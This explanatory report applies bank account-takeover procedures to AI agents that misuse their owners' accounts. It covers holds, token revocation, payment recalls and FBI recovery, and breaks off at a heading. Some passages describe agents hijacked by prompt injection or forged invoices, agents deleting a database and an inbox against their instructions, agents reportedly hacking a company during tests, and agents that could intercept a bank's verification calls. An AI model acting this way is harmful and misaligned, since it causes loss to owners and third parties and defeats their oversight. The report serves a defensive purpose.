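# Bank account-takeover procedures applied to AI agents that misuse their owner's accounts

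## Account takeover, and how an AI agent can misuse its owner's accounts

In an account takeover, an outsider uses someone's account after obtaining the means of access without the owner's consent. The means is usually a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, card number or software key. FinCEN's *Account Takeover Activity* (2011), an advisory from the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, distinguishes takeover from other computer intrusion because the primary target is the customer. The thief may not have broken into the bank at all, and the thief's access can look legitimate to the bank.

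An AI agent is an AI system that can act in accounts and online services on behalf of its owner, the person or firm that holds the account and deployed the agent. It can cause the same loss as a thief who takes over the account. Unlike the thief, the agent usually had permission to use the account, because the owner gave it the password or approved the connection. Banks built their takeover procedures to deal with thieves, and how well those procedures suit an agent depends on how much the owner's permission matters at each step.

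### How thieves take over accounts, and how often

Most takeovers begin with deception, going by the FBI's public alert *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (November 2025). A caller poses as bank staff, warns of suspicious charges and talks the customer into giving up the password and one-time code. The caller then logs in at the bank's real website and resets the password. In some schemes, the caller also claims that someone has bought firearms with the customer's details and brings in a fake police officer to collect more account information. Other thieves copy the bank's login page and buy search advertisements for it, so that customers looking for their bank land on the copy. Once inside, the thieves quickly wire the money out, often to accounts linked to cryptocurrency wallets, and in many cases they change the password to lock the owner out.

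In all of these schemes the customer typed or spoke the password herself, but US regulators still treat what follows as theft. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), if a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing account details, she has not legally given anyone access. The owner of an AI agent is in a more awkward position, since nobody lied to her about what the password was for.

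The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has the latest full-year figures. It lists about 4,700 account-takeover complaints for 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. The November alert had listed more than 5,100 complaints and over $262 million in losses since January. A running count cannot fall, so the FBI presumably sorted the complaints differently for the annual report, and the number of cases can only be given as around five thousand. Both sets of figures leave out victims who never filed. The annual report also says that some takeovers now move quickly, and that a single incident can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks through the Automated Clearing House, the US network for batch bank payments.

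Business email compromise, a related fraud, causes far larger losses than account takeover. Criminals use forged or hijacked email to get a payment sent to the wrong account. The FBI counted 24,768 complaints and just over $3 billion in losses from it in 2025. FinCEN (2016) distinguishes it from takeover because the email fraudster relies on a legitimate-looking payment instruction, which the bank then carries out. The distinction matters for agents because an agent that pays bills can act on a forged email without anyone compromising its credentials.

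When a customer reports a takeover, the bank stops further payments, tries to recover the money already sent, investigates who made the payment, decides under set rules who bears the loss, and restores the owner's access to a safe account. These tasks overlap, so a bank may be trying to recover a transfer while still investigating who sent it.

### How an agent gets into an account

The simplest way for an owner to give an agent access to her bank account is to share her username and password. The bank's systems then cannot tell the agent from the customer, as National Law Review (2026) explained in a legal update for banks. The agent can do whatever the customer can do online, which commonly includes paying strangers. It has the same limits as the customer, and the bank has no separate record of its actions. A second login check does little to prevent this, because an owner who wants the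 agent to log in will give it the code.

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts. In many of those cases, the customers had supplied their login details, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Several large banks responded by blocking agents' logins or by writing terms that put the risk on the customer.

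A limited access token is a software key that lets an outside service do particular things in an account, with the customer's approval and without the password. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup still allow this kind of access through open banking, in which customers share account data with outside companies. An agent that connects this way can read a balance but cannot pay a bill. Charles Schwab is building a similar connection. According to IBTimes UK, the permissions Schwab sets will make access read-only, because the technical standard behind the connection does not do so by itself.

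A token limits an agent only to the permissions its issuer set. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system in which agents ran identity checks for a consumer credit product. The software that managed access had no procedure for limiting a credential to one agent's job, so the agents ran on general-purpose service accounts with permissions far beyond what any single task required. Later reviews found permissions that no role could justify. This is one deployment, described by people who worked on it, and it concerned a lender's internal systems rather than a customer's checking account. Still, it is a reason to check what a "limited" credential permits before relying on it.

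Some tokens authorize payments. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, discusses a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would give agents spending limits and let their owners revoke access. The standard has seen little use so far.

The third route is a stored card. An agent with a card number can buy from merchants that accept the card, up to any limit, but it cannot log in to the online bank or send a wire with the number alone. An agent with a debit card and a mobile wallet could also send money to a person, using the same method as a fraudster. The CFPB describes consumers who load a debit card into a mobile wallet, from which a fraudster who gains control of the phone can start a transfer out of the checking account.

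An agent's access to an account is separate from how much its owner lets it do unasked. Mao and colleagues set out four levels of autonomy, from an agent that only gives advice to one that manages a portfolio without human approval of individual transactions. These levels describe how the agent is supposed to operate, but the damage it can do when it operates differently depends on its access. A budgeting assistant that holds the banking password can do as much in the account as an agent set up to run the household's finances, even if its owner only wanted a chart of her grocery spending.

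### Three causes of misuse

**Stolen credentials.** A thief may steal the owner's password, token or card number from the agent or from its supplier, the company that provides it. The thief then logs in and sends himself money, and the agent has no part in the payment. National Law Review lists the compromise of credentials held on the agent's side among banks' current concerns. The CFPB describes the same kind of fraud without an agent. A consumer shares account details with a merchant, lender or employer, and a fraudster then hacks that company's computers and uses the bank's own payment app to push money out of the account. The CFPB classes the transfer as unauthorized. The same fraud could follow a hack of an agent supplier, which may hold a great many banking passwords if its product relies on them.

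**A hijacked agent.** An outsider can steer the agent without taking its credentials. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a message, and the agent's language model treats them as authoritative. The agent then makes the payment with its own valid access. Filtering helps only partly. Guda and colleagues describe a system that kept raw documents away from the model and passed on only selected fields, but they concluded that a crafted value in one of those fields could still get through.

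People fall for a simpler version of the same trick. The FBI describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to close on a property in March 2025. The buyer received an email that seemed to come from the title company, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. An agent that pays invoices reads emails of this kind. The attacker may not need a hidden command, because a false account number in a plausible message can be enough. An agent that pays because of such a message counts as hijacked, since an outsider steered it.

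**An agent exceeding its instructions.** Sometimes the agent does what its owner did not ask for and no outsider is involved. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) gives two cases, and both destroyed data rather than money. An agent from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, deleted a company's database despite rules against destructive actions. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted the entire inbox of an AI security researcher at Meta who had set it to manage her or his mail. (Agents can also harm people who have no connection to the owner, as OpenAI's did when they hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during tests, and that raises separate problems.)

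The evidence for this last cause is thinner in bank accounts. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* relays a report by the news site Axios that some agents had acted independently of their users' instructions, for example by contacting bank call centres. The claim rests on unnamed sources at the banks. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* points out that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorized transfers or customer losses. The investor David Sacks, quoted by Blaze Media, thinks most of the activity was customers sharing their logins so that agents could act for them. His reading fits the public facts reasonably well. There is good evidence that agents are inside accounts, but not that they have begun to lose their owners' money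 there on any scale.

### The innocent owner

Takeover procedures protect a victim, so the comparison applies only if the agent's owner resembles one. An owner is innocent if they did not intend the harmful act, did not profit from it and did not let it continue once they knew about it.

The first condition excludes customers who tell an agent to pay a friend and then report the payment as theft, and the second excludes those who keep what the agent bought. Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic transfers, has similar exclusions. Under it, a transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer acted with fraudulent intent or benefited from it. The remaining condition concerns timing. An owner who notices a strange payment on Monday but leaves the agent running until Friday may be innocent of that loss but not of another on Thursday.

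The definition deliberately leaves out carelessness. Someone who gives a new assistant her main banking password may have been unwise, but she did not want the money taken and did not benefit from the loss. Innocence does not determine who pays, because the law or a contract can still make an innocent owner bear the whole loss.

### Two invented examples

Both of the following cases are invented.

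Ana has $9,000 in her checking account and has given an AI assistant her banking password. One day $2,400 goes from the account to a stranger by instant payment. She reports it to the bank the next day. An hour after her report another $600 leaves, because nobody ended the session, the period during which a login keeps working without a fresh password. She has $6,000 left. The same facts can have any of three causes:

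- Variant 1: a thief stole Ana's password from the agent supplier and made the payments himself.
- Variant 2: an outsider hijacked the assistant, which made the payments on the outsider's instructions.
- Variant 3: the assistant misread its task and made the payments with no outsider involved.

Ana is an innocent owner in every variant. The $600 does not change that, because she had already told the bank and so had not let the misuse continue. Her bank statement would show the same two debits in each variant. Only variant 1 is account takeover in the strict sense, because an outsider obtained the means of access without her consent. In variants 2 and 3, she had given account access to the software that sent the money.

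In the other example, a company's invoice-paying agent receives a forged email and wires $180,000 to the account named in it. The company's bank then sends a recall, a request to the receiving bank to return money already sent. When the recall arrives, $110,000 is still in the account and $70,000 is gone. Nobody at the company intended the payment or gained from it, and nobody let the agent go on paying once they knew, so the company is an innocent owner too. Its agent was hijacked in the sense that an outsider's message steered it, but nobody stole a credential, and the payment order did come from the company. The company also lacks one protection that Ana may have, because Regulation E covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

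## Stopping further losses with holds and revoked access

An hour after Ana reported the first payment, she lost another $600. The bank's most urgent job after a report is to prevent further losses. It can do this before anyone knows whether a thief, a hijacked assistant or the assistant's own mistake caused the first loss.

### What a bank can stop in the first hour

The bank's options range from a hold on one payment to a freeze on the whole account. Broader measures protect more money but interrupt more of the owner's ordinary transactions.

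| Measure | What it stops | What it costs an innocent owner | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | A transfer that has not yet left the bank | A late fee or a lost purchase, if the payment was genuine | Staff release or cancel the payment once they have an answer |
| End all sessions | Everyone logged in at that moment | A fresh login | The owner logs in again |
| Block a channel or device | Payments by one route, such as online transfers or a particular phone | Bills she pays by that route | Staff reopen the route after checking her identity |
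| Replace credentials | New logins or purchases with the old password, card or key | Some days without a card, and failed subscriptions | The new credential takes over |
| Freeze the account | All outgoing payments | Missed rent, payroll and bills, and no cash | Staff lift the freeze after an identity check and a review |

A hold on one payment works only while the money is still at the bank. Instant payments leave within seconds, so the bank's software usually has to stop them. Ana called a day too late for a hold on the $2,400.

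The bank has to end open sessions and replace the password together, because anyone with the old password can log in again after a session ends, and an open session may continue after the password changes. Blocking a device helps when the payments come from a stolen phone, but it does less against an agent running on its supplier's servers, which may connect from a different machine each time.

A freeze protects the most money but is hardest on the owner. Ana had $6,600 left when she called. A freeze would have stopped the assistant from using any of it, but it would also have stopped her from paying her landlord. A company whose bank freezes its main account the day before payday cannot pay its staff, so it has good reason to ask the bank to block the agent's access instead.

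The bank can take these measures whatever the cause. In all three variants of Ana's case, something has access to her account, and the bank can cut off that access based on her report alone, even if she doesn't know what went wrong and the bank hasn't decided whether she deserves a refund.

### Powers to delay a payment in the United States

In the United States, a bank's freedom to delay a payment depends heavily on its contract with the customer. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs wire transfers, a bank doesn't have to accept a payment order unless it has agreed to. It can reject the order by giving notice. If it does neither, the order lapses at the close of the fifth business day after it was due to be carried out, and the bank may owe interest if the customer's account held enough money to cover the order.

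For consumers' electronic transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for damages if it fails to make a properly instructed transfer on time and in line with the account's terms. Banks commonly reserve the right in those terms to refuse or delay payments that look suspicious. Neither statute sets a fixed period for which a bank may hold a payment on suspicion of fraud. Some states let banks delay payments when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older or vulnerable customer.

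Regulation E also lets a consumer stop a recurring electronic payment by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. That helps with a subscription the agent started, but not with a payment due in less than three business days.

Banks have begun to write terms aimed at agents. Wells Fargo's new online agreement, which takes effect on November 24, 2026, lets the bank limit or end an agent's access at any time. The agreement also disclaims any duty to monitor what agents do, according to National Law Review, so customers cannot count on the bank to notice a problem before they do. Charles Schwab's chief executive said that 10 to 20 times a week the firm stops unauthorized agents that try to move client money. That is a small number for a firm with millions of customers, and some of those agents were presumably doing what their owners had asked.

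### The UK's four-day delay

In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), in force since October 30, 2024, allows a bank to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the order. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and must end the delay by the close of the fourth business day after receipt. If an order arrives on a Thursday, the deadlines are Friday and the following Wednesday.

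The bank may use the time only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to pay. By the end of the next business day it must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons and anything it needs from her. It must also cover any charges and interest that the delay causes, even if it never makes the payment. The rule applies to sterling payments that the payer sends within the UK, but not to payments that a merchant initiates, such as most card purchases.

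The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets the threshold for delaying a payment above speculation and below knowledge. The suspicion needs a factual basis, and an unusual payment is only a reason to look further. During the delay, the money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but the customer cannot spend it. Once the bank has established that it should pay, it must do so at once and not wait for the fourth day. Compensation for the delay is limited. For example, it would cover a late fee on a credit card but not the profit from an investment the customer missed.

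The wording suits a hijacked agent, because an outsider's fraud led to the order. It suits an agent that misread its task less well, because nobody was dishonest. The bank could still hold the payment at first, when all it can see is an odd transfer to a stranger. But if the customer then explains that her own assistant made a mistake, the suspicion of fraud disappears. British law generally does not let a payer withdraw an order after the bank has received it, unless the bank agrees. A sensible bank would presumably agree rather than send money its customer has just said she does not want sent, but the 2024 rule does not require it to. (The rule also applies only to payments the customer authorized, and whether an agent's payment counts as one is a separate question.)

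Larger businesses can contract out of the rule, so a company that relies on an invoice-paying agent should check whether it has done so. The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to treat orders from a payment initiation service (a company that starts payments from a customer's account at her request) like orders from the customer herself, unless there is evidence for treating them differently. The guidance does not mention AI agents, but by the same reasoning a bank would need more than an agent's involvement to justify delaying a payment.

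A delay also depends on the bank reaching the right person. If the assistant reads Ana's email and app notifications, it may answer when the bank asks her about a payment the assistant made. Even a phone call is not a perfect check, since unnamed bank sources report that agents have contacted call centres. The bank needs a way to reach Ana that the assistant does not control, such as a call to a number the bank has had on file for years or a visit to a branch.

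There is little evidence on how often banks use the four days. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2024 that it planned to collect data on delays, and it asked firms to record how long each one lasted and whether the payment went through. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, looked at rules on refunds for customers tricked into sending money. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists the delayed-payments law as out of scope. The evaluation found that stronger fraud controls added friction mainly to higher-risk payments, including international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. One firm in the evaluation had begun holding and releasing higher-risk payments as part of a larger anti-fraud programme, and said its losses were about half what it had forecast,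 but it is not known how much of the difference came from the holds.

### Singapore's kill switch and 24-hour hold

Bank customers in Singapore can freeze their own accounts with an emergency "kill switch". The Monetary Authority of Singapore and Association of Banks in Singapore (2022) announced it in June 2022, to be fully in place by October 31. Customers activate it in the banking app or by calling the bank's hotline. According to *Kill Switch*, a page from Singapore's anti-scam service ScamShield, it freezes all the customer's current and savings accounts, including joint ones. It stops transfers, card purchases, cash withdrawals, bill payments and standing instructions, and branches cannot process transactions either.

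The switch would work well against an agent because the customer can use it at any hour without persuading a call-centre worker that her assistant has gone wrong. But the freeze would also stop her rent payments and keep anyone who shares the account from using their money. The bank should require proof of identity that the agent cannot supply before it lifts the freeze. Otherwise an agent with the banking password might be able to undo it.

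Singapore's major retail banks also place holds automatically. Since October 15, 2025, they have held some digital payments for 24 hours, or rejected them, when an account is emptying quickly, as the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) explains. CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* gives the threshold as more than half withdrawn over 24 hours from an account with a balance of at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700). Banks have a strong incentive to comply because one that fails to block or hold such payments must repay the victim in full, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Banks to have real time fraud detection from mid 2025*.

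An automatic hold of this kind applies whatever the cause, so it would stop an agent's payments as readily as a thief's. It would not have stopped Ana's payments, because her $9,000 balance is far below the threshold and the two payments together came to only a third of her balance.

The hold disrupts an innocent owner less than the kill switch does. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs on banks enhanced fraud surveillance safeguards against rapid account draining* (2025) lists exemptions for recurring standing instructions, recurring direct debits and payments to billing organizations that the bank recognizes. Customers cannot approve other recipients in advance. The exemptions would let rent and electricity payments go through, but an agent that can set up standing instructions could use them to get around the hold. A bank that knows an agent is involved would do better to exempt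 only instructions set up before the first disputed payment.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) says that a substantial number of flagged transactions prove to be legitimate, but it doesn't give the share or the number of times customers have used the kill switch. The *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (2025) replies to two newspaper readers, one who objected that banks were holding up genuine transfers and another who wanted to exempt transfers between a customer's own accounts.

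### Cutting off an agent

An agent may have several ways into an account, and closing one can leave the others open. Changing the password stops the agent from logging in with the old one, but it may not stop access through a token, which works without the password. Because only some services cancel existing tokens when the password changes, the owner also has to remove the agent from the account's list of connected apps.

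Changing an online banking password does not stop an agent from using a stored card, because the card number stays the same. Replacing the card may not stop the purchases either. Card networks run services that send a new card's details to merchants that stored the old one, so that subscriptions do not fail. To stop the payments, the owner should ask the bank whether it can block the merchant or exclude the new card from those updates, and should delete the card from the agent's settings.

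Revoking a token can also take longer than it appears to. Many services use a standard called OAuth, which commonly gives an agent two tokens. The access token gets the agent into the account and often expires within about an hour. The refresh token lasts longer and lets the agent get a new access token when the old one expires. To revoke access, the owner or the agent supplier asks the issuing service to cancel the tokens. Cancelling only the access token achieves little, because the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

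The lag depends on how a service checks access tokens. If it asks the issuer about the token at every request, revocation takes effect almost at once. Many services save time by checking only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry date, which are both in the token. These services keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. If the issuer creates a one-hour token at 10:00 and the owner cancels it at 10:05, the agent may be able to use it for another 55 minutes. For the read-only connections that JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup allow, the delay would expose information but not money. If the token authorizes payments, the agent could have time to make another transfer.

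The bank can revoke only the access it controls. An assistant that runs errands may also have credentials for email, several shops, a travel account and a mobile wallet. Email access is the most urgent to revoke, because other services send password-reset links there. If Ana changes her banking password while the assistant can still read her email, the assistant, or an outsider who has hijacked it, may be able to reset the password again.

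Companies have a related problem when an agent runs on a general-purpose service account, like those in the system that Guda and colleagues described. If other software uses the same account, disabling it stops that software too, so the company may hesitate to disable it even when it urgently needs to stop the agent.

Banks must also be able to act when a customer reports an agent. National Law Review advises them to provide "a real revocation path", with scripts that prompt staff to record the agent's name and provider, and a way to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request. A note on Ana's file that her assistant no longer has permission may affect who bears a later loss, but it will not stop software that logs in with her password, because the bank's systems cannot tell that software from Ana.

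### Warnings between services

Ana can close all of these routes by hand, one service at a time. The Shared Signals standards are meant to let services exchange warnings automatically. Until recently, a service that accepted a login from another company had no standard way to receive warnings about later problems, and sessions could stay exposed "for days or weeks", according to *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (Knowles, 2025).

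The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for online identity, approved three specifications in September 2025 to fix this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends security messages to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines messages about changes to a session, and Risk Information Sharing and Coordination defines messages about changes to an account's security.

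In Ana's case, the bank could end her sessions and message the agent supplier, which would pause the assistant. A supplier that discovered a theft of stored passwords could likewise alert every affected bank within seconds, before most customers had noticed anything. The standard already allows for software as well as people. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes messages that let the recipient reduce access for "human or robotic users".

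Services can exchange these messages only if they have arranged to do so and share a way to identify the customer. The recipient also has to act on the warning. In *Why CAEP matters now*, Tulshibagwale (2025) lists Google, Apple, IBM, Jamf, Okta, SailPoint and his own company, SGNL, among the adopters. He has a commercial interest in the standard, and none of the companies he names is a bank.

The rules for making different companies' systems work together are also unfinished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group decided in September 2026 to revise its draft and restart a 15-day review followed by a 60-day one, so final approval is unlikely before December 2026.

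Frontier Economics found that UK payment firms still struggled to share fraud data with each other in real time, partly because sharing becomes valuable only when most firms take part and partly because smaller firms face higher costs for less benefit. Efforts to make sharing compulsory had stalled. Including agent suppliers would add many more companies to the network. Automatic warnings would also spread mistakes, so a false alarm at one bank could lock an innocent owner out of a dozen services. Ana should assume that nobody else knows about the problem until she tells them.

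### An order for the first steps

The bank, the owner and the agent supplier can work at the same time, but some steps need to come before others. A workable order is:

1. **The owner contacts the bank** through a device the agent cannot use, or freezes the account herself if the bank offers that. She identifies the disputed payment and names every agent with access.
2. **The bank ends all sessions and blocks new outgoing payments.** It does this before asking about the cause, and it holds any payment that has not yet left. Work on recovering the first payment starts in parallel.
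3. **The owner pauses the agent.** She should not delete it, because its records may later show what happened. If she cannot pause it, she asks the supplier to do so.
4. **The supplier stops all of the agent's work**, including scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. It revokes the tokens it holds for that owner and checks whether anyone has stolen her credentials.
5. **The owner secures her email and phone, then replaces the banking password.** After that she removes connected apps and replaces any card the agent held.
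6. **The bank looks for changes the agent may have made**, such as new payees, scheduled transfers and registered devices. It then narrows the block so that rent, payroll and ordinary bills can go out.

The block is deliberately wide at first. Starting with the narrowest measure and widening it after each new loss would give the agent more time, and software can make many payments in an hour. Delaying the owner's bills by a few hours usually does less damage than giving the agent that time, provided the bank narrows the block afterwards.

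The main addition to what banks already do is pausing the agent. The bank's own steps are still needed, because a thief with a copy of the password can keep sending himself money while the agent is paused. If the bank takes only its own steps, a faulty or hijacked agent may still be able to spend money at every other service it can reach.

### When nobody can reach the owner

Ana might be on a flight when the payments start, but her bank can act on its own suspicion. In Singapore, a payment under the 24-hour hold goes out when the hold ends unless the customer cancels it, so the agent's payment would go through if Ana didn't respond. In Britain, the bank has up to four business days to reach her or get an answer from someone else. If it is still suspicious after that, it must pay or refuse under the ordinary rules. Some firms asked for more guidance on that situation, and the Financial Conduct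 Authority replied that a delay does not change the grounds for refusing a payment.

Police can help, though usually not in the first few minutes. In Singapore, the police pass victims' account details to banks, which may then freeze the accounts. But the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Replies to Parliamentary Questions* tells victims to contact the bank themselves or use the kill switch, because the police have many other tasks when a report arrives. Singapore's police can also order banks to restrict a scam victim's account for up to 30 days at a time, while leaving the victim money for daily expenses.

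The agent supplier may be the quickest to act if it notices the misuse, since it can stop the agent without the bank's help. It needs permission in its contract to do so and a clear rule about when to do it, because pausing the agent over every unusual purchase will also cause missed bills.

A company can avoid much of this difficulty by authorizing several people to stop its agent, with at least one of them always on call. Guda and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have real authority to halt it. An invoice-paying agent may not count as high-risk, but the company in the $180,000 case would need such a person just as much, because its agent may go on paying other invoices to the same false account until somebody stops it.

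### Ana's second payment

Ana's bank had an hour to prevent the $600 payment. If it had only told her to change her password, the open session could have continued and the payment could still have gone through. If she had only paused the assistant, she would have stopped a payment made by the assistant but not one made by a thief. Both ending the session and changing the password would have worked in all three variants, as long as the assistant could not get the new password from her email.

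The bank could have taken those steps without knowing that an AI agent was involved. Singapore's regulator expects banks to suspend further transactions promptly when a customer reports a fraudulent one, and Ana's report would have justified the same response. A block on new outgoing transfers would have kept the $6,600 in her account while the bank checked which scheduled payments were her own, and her rent could then have gone out on time.

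## Recovering money that has already left

Ana's $2,400 had reached a stranger's account the day before she called. Her bank could block further payments on its own, but the money was at another bank, so her bank had to ask for it back. The payment method determines whether the other bank must agree.

### Rules for each type of payment

| Payment | Who asks for the money back | Ground | Deadline | Must the other side comply? |
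|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH debit from a consumer's account | The consumer's bank, which sends the payment back | She states in writing that she did not authorize it | Up to 60 days | Yes, if the return meets the rules |
| ACH credit | The sender's bank | Any reason | None stated; the recipient's bank must answer in 10 banking days | No |
| Wire | The sender, through its bank | An unauthorized order, a duplicate, a payee the sender did not owe, or too large an amount | No fixed deadline | No, the recipient's bank must agree |
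| Instant payment (RTP network) | The sender's bank | Any reason | None stated; an answer is due in 10 banking days, or later for fraud claims | No |
| Instant payment (FedNow) | The sender's bank | Fraud, error or another reason | 60 days, except for fraud reports | No |
| Credit card | The cardholder, through the bank that issued the card | An unauthorized charge, or goods that never came or were not as agreed | By law, 60 days from the first statement showing the charge; card networks often allow about 120 days | Yes, unless the merchant proves its case |
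| Cryptocurrency | The victim or the police | Theft or fraud | None | Only under a court order or similar legal power |

An ACH payment is either a debit, in which a company pulls money out of the customer's account, as a gym does for its monthly fee, or a credit, in which the customer's bank pushes money to someone else. Debits are much easier to undo. A consumer's bank can return an unauthorized debit weeks later, once it has her signed statement, according to BankersHub's *Know Your Rights and Responsibilities*, a guide for banks. Ordinary returns have to go out within two banking days, so a business that finds a strange debit from its own account at the end of the month is usually too late.

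Thieves inside an account usually send credits, and so do agents that pay bills. Since October 2024, the sender's bank has been able to ask for a credit back for any reason, under rules from Nacha, the association that writes the ACH rulebook. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*, the recipient's bank has to answer but can refuse. The sender's bank must also indemnify it, which means covering its losses if returning the money turns out to be wrong. (For plain errors such as a duplicate payment, the sender's bank can instead send a reversing entry within five banking days.)

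If the recipient's bank suspects fraud, it may also act without waiting for a request, by returning the credit within two banking days or withholding the money from its customer while it checks with the sender's bank. ACH payments often take a day or more to settle, so a bank sometimes catches one before the recipient can spend any of the money.

A company can cancel a wire without its bank's agreement only if the bank still has time to act before accepting the order. After that, the bank must agree, and if it has already sent its own order to the next bank, it must cancel that order too. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, cancellation also requires one of the grounds in the table, even if all the banks agree. These rules are in Article 4A, and the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) contains that state's version. If the bank agrees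 to try a late cancellation, the company normally has to cover the bank's costs, including reasonable attorney's fees, even if the attempt fails.

A cancellation must also pass the security procedure, the method the bank and its customer agreed on for checking that an order is genuine, unless the bank waives this requirement. A company that gave its invoice-paying agent the only credentials for that procedure could struggle to cancel the agent's payment.

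Instant payments are harder to get back. On the RTP network, nobody can cancel or reverse a payment after the recipient's bank accepts it, according to *Payments Pulse* (2023) from The Clearing House, which runs the network. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but it cannot ask again about the same payment once the recipient's bank has answered. The standard reasons for refusal include an empty account, the recipient's own decision and "No Answer From Customer", according to Cross River's *Request and response codes*, so a recipient may be able to keep the money by ignoring his bank's calls.

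FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment network, lets the recipient's bank return all or part of a payment. If the bank is suspicious when the payment arrives, it can also accept the payment without crediting its customer, investigate until midnight on the next business day, and then block the money or send it back. Otherwise, under the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026), the recipient gets the money within seconds, long before someone like Ana has noticed anything.

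A cardholder can often reverse a purchase even if the merchant objects. She disputes the charge with the bank that issued her card, which refunds her and sends a chargeback, a demand for the money, through the card network to the merchant's bank. The merchant's bank then takes the money from the merchant, who can contest the chargeback with evidence that she authorized the purchase. In *The Next AI Frontier*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a merchant can prove authorization when an AI agent placed the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to provide that proof. It keeps a signed record of the customer's instructions, such as a price limit, and another of the purchase. These records help the merchant if the agent stayed within the limit and the cardholder if it overspent.

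A cryptocurrency transfer has no issuing bank and no chargeback. Once the network confirms the transfer, only whoever controls the receiving wallet can send the money back. The victim's best hope is that the thief moves it to an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because an exchange can freeze a customer's account. In 2022, the Justice Department announced an FBI unit for tracing and seizing cryptocurrency, according to JD Supra. Victims reported $11.4 billion in losses through cryptocurrency in 2025, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI's complaint center, according to Tom's Hardware's *$21 billion stolen from more than 1 million Americans due to cybercrime*.

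### The FBI's Recovery Asset Team

The FBI set up its Recovery Asset Team in 2018 to get suspect accounts frozen faster than banks do through ordinary requests. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the victim first asks her bank for a recall and a hold-harmless letter, a form of indemnity. She also files a complaint on the Internet Crime Complaint Center's website with full details of the payment. If the case meets the team's criteria, the team sends those details to its contact at the recipient's bank and asks for a freeze. When the bank replies, the team informs the local FBI office.

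It can matter a great deal who contacts the recipient's bank. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email from someone posing as their attorneys. They reported the fraud to their own bank, and their real attorneys tried but failed to reach the recipient's bank. After the buyers filed a complaint, the team asked for a freeze and learned that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

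For money sent abroad, the police or the FBI can refer the complaint to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. FinCEN then encourages its counterpart in the other country to stop the money and return it under that country's laws. Victims should not contact FinCEN themselves. FinCEN has the best chance of recovering a wire if the victim reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). The complaint must name both account holders and both banks, with account numbers, countries, the date and the amount. An owner should be able to find these details without the agent's help, since she should have paused it by then.

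The FBI's figures for 2025 are the latest for a full year:

| Destination | Cases | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Foreign accounts | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

(The attempted theft for foreign accounts is the total minus the US figure.)

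The FBI's 58% success rate is based on dollars, not victims, so one large wire can outweigh a hundred small payments. The average case involved about $298,000, more than a hundred times what Ana lost. For victims aged 60 and over, whose cases averaged about $102,000, the team helped freeze half the money. The FBI gives no rate for payments as small as Ana's.

The rate also excludes losses the team did not pursue. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to internet crime in 2025, according to AARP's *New FBI Report*. The team's cases involved $1.16 billion, less than 6% of that total. Some of the rest was probably unrecoverable before anyone reported it.

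Frozen money may also take a long time to reach the victim, if it ever does. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported $362.6 million to FinCEN's program. Foreign partners froze $182.2 million of it, but only $95.5 million went back to victims that year, or 26% of what they had reported. Victims may still get some of the rest back. Since 2015, FinCEN and its partners have returned about 56% of the money they froze. FinCEN helps with the FBI's foreign cases, so some of the same money probably appears in both agencies' figures.

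### How the money gets away

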